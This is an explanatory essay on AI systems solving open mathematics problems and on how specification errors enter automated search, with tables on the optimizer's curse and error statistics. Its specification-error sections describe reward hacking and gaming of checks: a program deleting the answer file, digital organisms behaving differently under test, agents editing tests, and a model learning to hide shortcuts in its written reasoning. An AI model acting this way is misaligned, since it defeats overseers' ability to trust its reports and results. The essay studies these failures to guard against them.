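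The Unique Games Conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture in October 2026. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reprints a message from the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" (a way of encoding information). That goes further than the unit distance proof, which combined known tools. In May, Gowers had been relieved that the model had found a counterexample instead of a proof, because he could more easily imagine a computer finding a counterexample by luck. That reason for relief does not apply to the October result.

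### Problems that people had to restate first

A year earlier, people had to do more to prepare an old problem for a machine. Someone had to write a program to score candidate solutions for each of the 67 problems that Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner collected before AlphaEvolve could work on them. The system then matched the best known result on most of the problems and improved on several. Understanding AI points out that people also had to turn the output into usable mathematics, and that the method did not suit conceptual questions with no number to optimize.

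Human help affected the outcome in some of those problems, as with the hint about Nikodym sets and the smoother score for touching cylinders. Finding out how often this happens would require running all 67 problems both with and without the help, since single cases such as the uncertainty inequality can't show the frequency.

Restating a problem for a machine can also do harm. A natural way to turn the unit distance problem into an optimization task is to fix the number of points and count the pairs that are one unit apart. A search that scored sets of a thousand points this way would have favoured a square grid over the new construction. A grid of 1,296 points has 7,632 unit distances, while a 1,345-point arrangement built in a similar way to the new construction has only 5,916. The new construction beats the grid only for enormous sets. Even with Sawin's exponent, the factor n^0.014 doesn't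 reach 2 until n is about 3 × 10²¹. OpenAI's model avoided this problem because it worked from Erdős's general statement.

The model also worked without a separate program to organize its search for a proof. In their 2026 study of formal proofs, Tsoukalas and colleagues had also found that a very simple procedure could compete with a more elaborate one. A strong model seems to need little else when a proof checker can reliably verify its work.

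### Unequal effort and unreported failures

The natural experiment is imperfect because the people and the machines did not make comparable efforts. Noga Alon believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the unit distance problem, but most of that effort probably went into proving the conjecture. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, thinks that the experts who studied the solution could have found a counterexample themselves if somebody had assembled them a month earlier and asked for one. In her view, people failed mainly because they were looking for a proof. Nobody can test this on the same problem now that the answer is known.

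People were also still making progress. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof. The human baseline for comparison was therefore still improving, though decades without a solution suggest that it was improving slowly.

The choice of problems affects the comparison too. Daniel Litt observes that a person picks a few questions out of curiosity, whereas the best autonomous results have come from models that were run on whole lists of problems and solved some of them. Erdős's problems suit this approach because he posed so many and Bloom keeps them on a website. In April 2026, Bloom included the unit distance problem in a list of the ten best, partly to show that not all of Erdős's problems were trivial, and the model solved it a month later.

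If a company tries 500 open problems and solves five, the public hears about the five solutions, although the success rate is 1 percent. Wood warns that the published proof doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. We know about the 650 failed ideas about the Riemann hypothesis because the same project later produced something worth publishing. Because of this selective reporting, the solutions, though real, are a poor guide to how likely a model is to solve the next problem it gets.

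The solvers also learned from human mathematics. The unit distance proof relies on work by Golod and Shafarevich, by Ellenberg and Venkatesh, and by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, and Wood notes that OpenAI's paper did not properly cite some closely related ideas. This reliance matters for assigning credit, but it doesn't explain why the model succeeded where people had failed, because both had access to the same papers. The model's advantage was that it could draw on all of them and keep pursuing approaches that a person would have abandoned.

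### Choosing questions when solving is cheap

When solving gets faster, stating the question and checking the answer take up a larger share of the work, even if nobody gets better at asking questions. Suppose a project takes one month to state its question, eight months to solve it and one month to check the answer. If solving becomes a hundred times faster, the project takes just over two months, and stating the question and checking the answer each account for 48 percent of the work instead of 10.

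OpenAI released 372 results on the day it released the Unique Games proof, and Aaronson wrote the next day that people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs. Some had Lean certificates, which can establish that a proof is correct without explaining it. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper unreadable without AI. She also imagined a "heavenly" future for people with creative ideas, which AI could check and carry out.

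Mathematicians usually want understanding from a solution, and solving a famous problem is only a proxy for it. In Alon and colleagues' paper, Bloom judges an AI-generated proof by whether it teaches people something new about the problem. Bloom gives the unit distance proof "a moderated yes", because the proof reveals more uses for number theory but brings no powerful new geometric tools. The instruction "settle this conjecture" therefore has the same weakness as "maximize this bracket's stiffness", because a solver can follow it without giving people what they wanted. This weakness is more serious in some cases than in others. The unit distance proof led people to solve a second problem within weeks, and Tao's explanation makes the Jacobian counterexample intelligible.

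In other sciences, AI's effect depends on how quickly researchers can check an answer. A mathematical conjecture has an exact test, whereas a hypothesis about bacteria or battery materials may need years of laboratory work. Generating hypotheses faster then lengthens the queue for the laboratory, so choosing the right ones becomes more valuable. Researchers may gain a great deal by turning part of an open-ended question into something a computer can check, as AlphaFold2's developers did when they limited themselves to predicting a protein's final shape.

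People may not always be the ones who choose the questions. OpenAI wrote in May that people choose the problems that matter and decide what to pursue next. In the paper on the same result, Gowers guessed that AI would soon become good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. The 2026 solutions can't settle this disagreement, because in every case described here, someone had posed the question long before.

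Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a harder test, which The Free Press Journal described in October 2026. A system would learn only what people knew in 1911 and then try to derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The system couldn't have read the answer, but it would still have some human framing to work from. By 1911, Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable in a small enough region, and astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. A system that had read all this would already have much of the question. To test whether it could find the question itself, the experimenters would need an earlier cut-off, perhaps 1906, and a prompt that didn't mention gravity.

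## Where specification errors enter

A solver can prove a statement exactly as written and still leave the intended question open. In late 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, Erdős problem 124, which concerns writing whole numbers as sums of powers. Within hours, Aristotle produced a proof that the Lean checker accepted. Terence Tao then explained that Erdős had stated the problem in three papers and left out a key hypothesis in two of them. Without that hypothesis, the problem follows from a known result, and Aristotle had solved this easier version.

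The proof was correct, but the statement contained a specification error, because it did not match what Erdős had meant. Such errors can enter at any step between the first statement of a need and the final check of a design.

### The need, the objective and the constraints

A proof checker checks a proof against a formal statement, but it doesn't check whether the statement means what its author intended. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The claim that n − 1 is smaller than n for every natural number n is true in ordinary arithmetic but false in Lean, because both sides are 0 when n is 0. Someone who knows the language can catch this by trying small cases. For problem 124, comparing Erdős's three papers would have been enough to catch the error.

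Even when the need is clear, people can choose a bad measure of it. *Chapter 33. Control*, from the accident handbook *What Went Wrong?*, describes a water supply for firefighting with an alarm that sounded when the pressure fell. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but pressure trapped in the line kept the alarm silent. The designers wanted to know whether water was available and used pressure as a proxy. They could have found this flaw by listing the ways the supply might fail.

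A proxy can fail by accident, but a search is much more likely to find a gap between the proxy and the designer's goal, because it tries thousands of designs and keeps the highest scorers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic et al., 2018) collects many cases. In one, Peter Krčah wanted to evolve simulated creatures that jump, so he scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some creatures scored well by being tall and standing still.

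Krčah then scored each creature by the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. The search produced creatures with a heavy head on a long thin pole, which toppled over and swung their feet into the air. The scores alone suggested a nearly tenfold improvement in jumping, but anyone watching the simulation could see that the creatures were falling over instead.

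A missing constraint can have the same effect. Lehman and colleagues also describe GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs. Given a faulty sorting program, GenProg changed it to return an empty list every time. This passed the test, which checked that no item was out of order but not that the output contained the same items as the input. A second programmer trying to cheat the test might have found this gap within minutes.

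A constraint can also be too strict. In the uncertainty inequality, neither the function f nor its Fourier transform may be greater than 0 at the point zero. Gideoni and colleagues note in a footnote that the AlphaEvolve paper mistakenly requires a value below 0. All the functions in that search equal 0 there, so a checker that followed the printed condition would reject every one of them, including the record. The misprint doesn't invalidate AlphaEvolve's bound, because the functions satisfy the correct condition. Readers could catch the mistake by comparing the paper with its 2017 source.

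Anyone who built a checker from the misprint would notice the mistake quickly, because no candidate would pass. The empty-list error is more dangerous because an empty list gets a perfect score.

### The evaluator and the search space

An evaluator can contain errors even when the objective and constraints are right. Lehman and colleagues describe Robert Feldt's attempt to evolve a controller for a system that stops landing aircraft with a cable. The simulator penalized large forces on the aircraft and the pilot. But numbers too large for the computer's memory rolled over to zero, so a controller that applied an enormous force could get a perfect score. A programmer could have caught this by testing the simulator with extreme values before the search began.

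In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a real programmable chip instead of a simulated one. Each configuration was scored on how well it distinguished two tones. The resulting circuit used fewer than 40 logic gates and had no clock, the regular signal that keeps most digital circuits in step. One group of gates had no logical connection to the rest, yet the circuit didn't work properly without it. The circuit also performed worse when Thompson moved it to another region of the same chip.

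Thompson wanted to see what evolution could do with the physics of a real chip, so the circuit's dependence on one chip was a finding rather than a mistake. For a manufacturer, the same set-up would contain a specification error, because customers need a circuit that works on every chip of the same type and the evaluator tested only one. The manufacturer could catch the error by scoring each candidate on several chips at different temperatures.

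Errors in the search space are harder to notice, because a search that excludes the best designs may still return good ones. On the uncertainty inequality, every search using a formula with only four coefficients stopped at the same value, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that no better value exists. Gideoni and colleagues found a lower value by using eight coefficients. They think that even more would probably lower it further, but their calculations became unstable when they tried, so the new search space has a practical limit too. A mathematician can look for such errors by asking whether each limit in the framing comes from the problem or was merely convenient.

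### The score and the final check

People can also apply a well-designed score to the wrong output. Suppose a company intends to penalize a language model for taking shortcuts during training, but a coding mistake applies the penalty to what the model writes about its reasoning. The model could then learn to stop mentioning its shortcuts while still taking them.

An engineer could catch this error before training by printing a few examples of exactly what the penalty receives. After training, only someone who measured the model's shortcuts as well as what it wrote about them would notice it.

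Program search can itself break the connection between score and output. In another of Lehman and colleagues' cases, a program deleted the file of correct answers. The test then had nothing to compare the output with and gave the program a perfect score. The person who set up the test could have made the answer file read-only.

The final check determines whether an earlier error does any harm, although it is outside the framing. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to exclude mutations that made them copy faster. His system tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed the fast ones, but the copying rate in the main population eventually began to rise anyway. The organisms had evolved not to copy themselves when they received the inputs that occurred only in the test. This way of passing would have been harder if the test's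 inputs had looked like those in the main environment.

Several checks can also miss the same error. NASA's Genesis capsule, which brought back samples of the solar wind, crashed in Utah in 2004 because its parachutes did not open. The design had its gravity switches backwards. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the design review and the verification process both missed the error, and a separate review team did not notice the gap in the verification. A test that subjected the finished unit to the deceleration of re-entry could have exposed the error, because it would not have relied on the drawings.

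### More search under the same error

A search can go wrong even when its evaluator has no loophole. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that whoever picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is right on average. The highest estimate tends to belong to an option that is good, overestimated by chance, or both.

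Suppose the true quality of candidate designs follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator adds an independent error with the same average and spread. The standard deviation of the scores is then √2, or about 1.41. The best of 10 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above. The winning scores therefore average about 2.2 and 4.6.

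The expected quality of a design with a given score is

score × Q²/(Q² + E²),

where Q is the standard deviation of quality and E is that of the error. Since both are 1 here, the winner's expected quality is half its score, 1.1 for the best of 10 and 2.3 for the best of 1,000. The longer search doubles the disappointment but also doubles the real quality, so it is still worth running.

This changes if the error includes rare, very large values. The last column of the table assumes that one design in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the evaluator and scores 10 although it is worth 0.

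| Designs tried | Winner's score, no flaw | Winner's quality, no flaw | Winner's quality with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

A search through 10 designs has a 1 percent chance of finding the flaw, and a search through 1,000 has a 63 percent chance. As the search grows, the winner's average quality rises and then falls, while its average score keeps rising towards 10. A team that tested its evaluator with a small search could easily conclude that the evaluator was sound.

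Quality can also fall without any rare flaw if the error tends to be high where quality is low. In the bell-curve model, this happens when the correlation between quality and error is below −Q/E. If the error varies twice as much as quality, a correlation of −0.6 is enough. The expected quality is then −0.19 for the top-scoring of 10 designs and −0.40 for the top-scoring of 1,000, so picking one at random would be better. The antibiotic search that gained predicted activity but lost drug-likeness had a conflict of this kind, though nobody has measured the correlation.

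Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values differed by a fixed step and calculated how disappointing the option that looked best would be on average. In 2007, they published a correction after Tim Nieman, a consultant at another organization, noticed a mistake in the simulation.

| Step between true values | Disappointment, as first published | Corrected | Chance of picking the best option |
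|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The correction doesn't describe the mistake, but the simulation may have subtracted the true value of the best option from the winning estimate, when it should have subtracted the true value of the option that was picked. Doing so gives figures close to the original ones. The results looked plausible because the disappointment still shrank as the options moved apart, and the two calculations give the same answer when all the options are equally good.

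### How often the specification is at fault

Lehman and colleagues collected memorable stories, so their paper can't show how often automated design goes wrong in these ways. The available counts come from conventional engineering. Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, classified safety-related errors found while testing the software of two spacecraft, 87 for Voyager and 122 for Galileo. In about half of them (52 percent for Voyager and 47 percent for Galileo), the software performed a required function incorrectly. Most kinds of fault arose mainly because developers had not recognized or understood a requirement. Nearly half of the safety-related errors with this cause involved a missing requirement.

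The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) examined 34 incidents involving control systems in *Out of control* (2003). The analysis dates from the first edition, published in 1995. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) gives the primary causes. The incident counts in the table are the only whole numbers that fit its percentages.

| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
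|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

FMLink concludes that about three-fifths of the failures were built in before operation began, but the three causes that come before operation add up to 65 percent, which is closer to two-thirds. The 44 percent is also imprecise because there were only 34 incidents. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 30 to 60 percent.

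A newer count, Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, covers 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, most of them in aerospace. Prokop finds that adding code could have averted 40 percent of them, usually by handling a situation that nobody had anticipated. Only 16 percent were programming errors in the traditional sense. In 85 percent, the software kept running and produced the wrong output.

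The three sources count different things, so it means little that each contains a figure between 40 and 50 percent. Classifying errors also takes judgement. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after a number became too large for the format that its navigation software used. Prokop's table lists this as a programming error, not as missing code. Easterbrook (2005), in lecture slides on the accident, traces it to software reused from Ariane 4. An analysis for the older rocket had shown that such a large number was physically impossible, and the engineers thought it unwise to change software that had worked well. On that account, the specification had not been updated to match a changed need.

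These are also shares of failures only, so they don't show how likely a new specification is to contain an error. But they are a reason to check the specification as carefully as the code. Complicated systems need further checks after the first. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, report that engineers of systems such as spacecraft keep discovering requirements after deployment.

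### What the remedies can catch

Testing designs on questions held back from the search is the easiest remedy for lucky scores and the one with the most direct evidence. Such a test exposed the inflated scores of the automatically designed scaffolds for mathematics questions. In the bell-curve model, a new score with an independent error is right on average, so the winner among 1,000 designs would score 2.3 instead of 4.6.

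The fresh score can also be noisy. Gideoni and colleagues recommend a final test on at least 300 questions, counting repetitions. During the search, retesting only the top fifth of the candidates uses about half the resources needed to test every candidate thoroughly.

If no fresh test is possible, statisticians can correct the winning score instead. Smith and Winkler discuss Bayesian methods, which pull each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. In the example with equal spreads, this halves every score. The correction stops the forecast from being too high on average, but it doesn't change which design wins unless some scores are more reliable than others. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared corrections for randomized experiments such as tests of two versions of a web page. The uncorrected score did best when the options differed greatly, but cross-fitting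 did best when they were similar. Cross-fitting uses one part of the data to pick the winner and another part to estimate its value.

Fresh tests and corrections don't help with an error that every test shares. Feldt's controller would have passed any number of new landings in the same simulator. Retesting also doesn't show which measure to use. Gideoni and colleagues imagine one scaffold that always gets 20 percent of the questions right and another that gets 12 percent nine times out of ten and 100 percent otherwise. The second has the higher average, 20.8 percent, but usually scores lower, so which one is better depends on what the scaffold is for.

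Using several objectives can reduce errors during the search if their errors differ. If four evaluators score each of 1,000 designs and their errors are independent, the design with the best average score has an expected quality of 2.9, compared with 2.3 for one evaluator. A search with one evaluator would need nearly 30,000 designs to do as well. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the quality rises only to 2.5, and if all four evaluators make the same errors, it stays at 2.3. There is less evidence from real searches. The vote among objectives for logic-puzzle solvers demoted one lucky solver, but a group of very similar objectives held most of the votes.

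Physical trials can catch errors that all the simulations share. They are expensive, so they usually come at the end and cover few designs. One of GE's finalist brackets and most of SAGA's antibiotic candidates failed at this stage. Thompson's circuit shows that the trials should also vary the conditions. Prokop recommends testing under realistic conditions and with abnormal inputs, and gives the example of F-22 fighter jets whose software failed when they crossed the international date line in 2007. Somebody could have written a date line requirement in advance, but Prokop suggests that a realistic test flight might have been a better way to find the problem.

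People can also inspect the results and revise the framing, which works well for errors that are easy to see, such as toppling creatures. But each revision tends to close only the loophole that somebody has just found. Krčah's second objective, for example, ruled out creatures that stood still but rewarded creatures that fell over. After each revision, people have to run the search again and inspect the new results.

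Disclosing the set-up does not alone prevent errors, but it lets outsiders look for them. Gideoni and colleagues found the misprint because the AlphaEvolve paper stated its condition, and Nieman found Smith and Winkler's mistake because they published their figures. These are individual cases, and no study has measured how many errors disclosure reveals. Gideoni and colleagues ask researchers who announce a discovery to disclose the domain knowledge and search set-up behind it, because these may have contributed more than the search procedure.

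Nobody seems to have compared all these remedies on the same set of errors. Their strengths differ enough that a team with a limited budget should combine them. It can first inspect the winners of a short search, which takes almost no effort, then run the long search with a test held back, and save physical trials for the few designs that pass that test.

### When AI writes the framing

Language models can remove some specification errors. The antenna system solved its tasks only when a second model checked each draft formula against the written requirements for errors such as a reversed constraint. People make such errors too, and a machine can check every line each time.

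But the second model can only compare the formula with the requirements it receives. If the requirements omit something, a formula that matches them omits it too. A model that built a checker from the AlphaEvolve paper might copy the misprinted condition, and nothing in either of Erdős's two incomplete statements would show a model that a hypothesis was missing.

The writer and the checker may also make the same mistakes. Prokop cites a study by Brilliant and colleagues of programs that different people wrote from the same specification. The programs failed together substantially more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. They also found that using different programming languages would not help much. Prokop concludes that the makers of a backup system should start from different requirements and keep the system separate through testing.

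The same reasoning applies to language models that check each other. Two copies of one model are probably a weaker safeguard than two models from different companies, but either pair may miss a gap in the requirements if both models work from the same document. A better check would be to give one model or person the written requirements and another only the original need, have each write a test, and investigate every design on which the tests disagree.

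The remaining errors tend to be in places that fewer people read. An engineer who writes an objective by hand has read it at least once. But when a system writes and revises its objectives over many rounds, as SAGA does in its autopilot mode, people may see only the initial goal and the final designs. If the system can also edit the test, as agents did in preliminary runs of the logic-puzzle experiment, a good score is weak evidence that it met the goal.

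So far, the evidence supports letting AI write the intermediate objectives while people keep control of the need and the final test. People then have less to read, but an error in the need or the test affects every objective the system derives from them.
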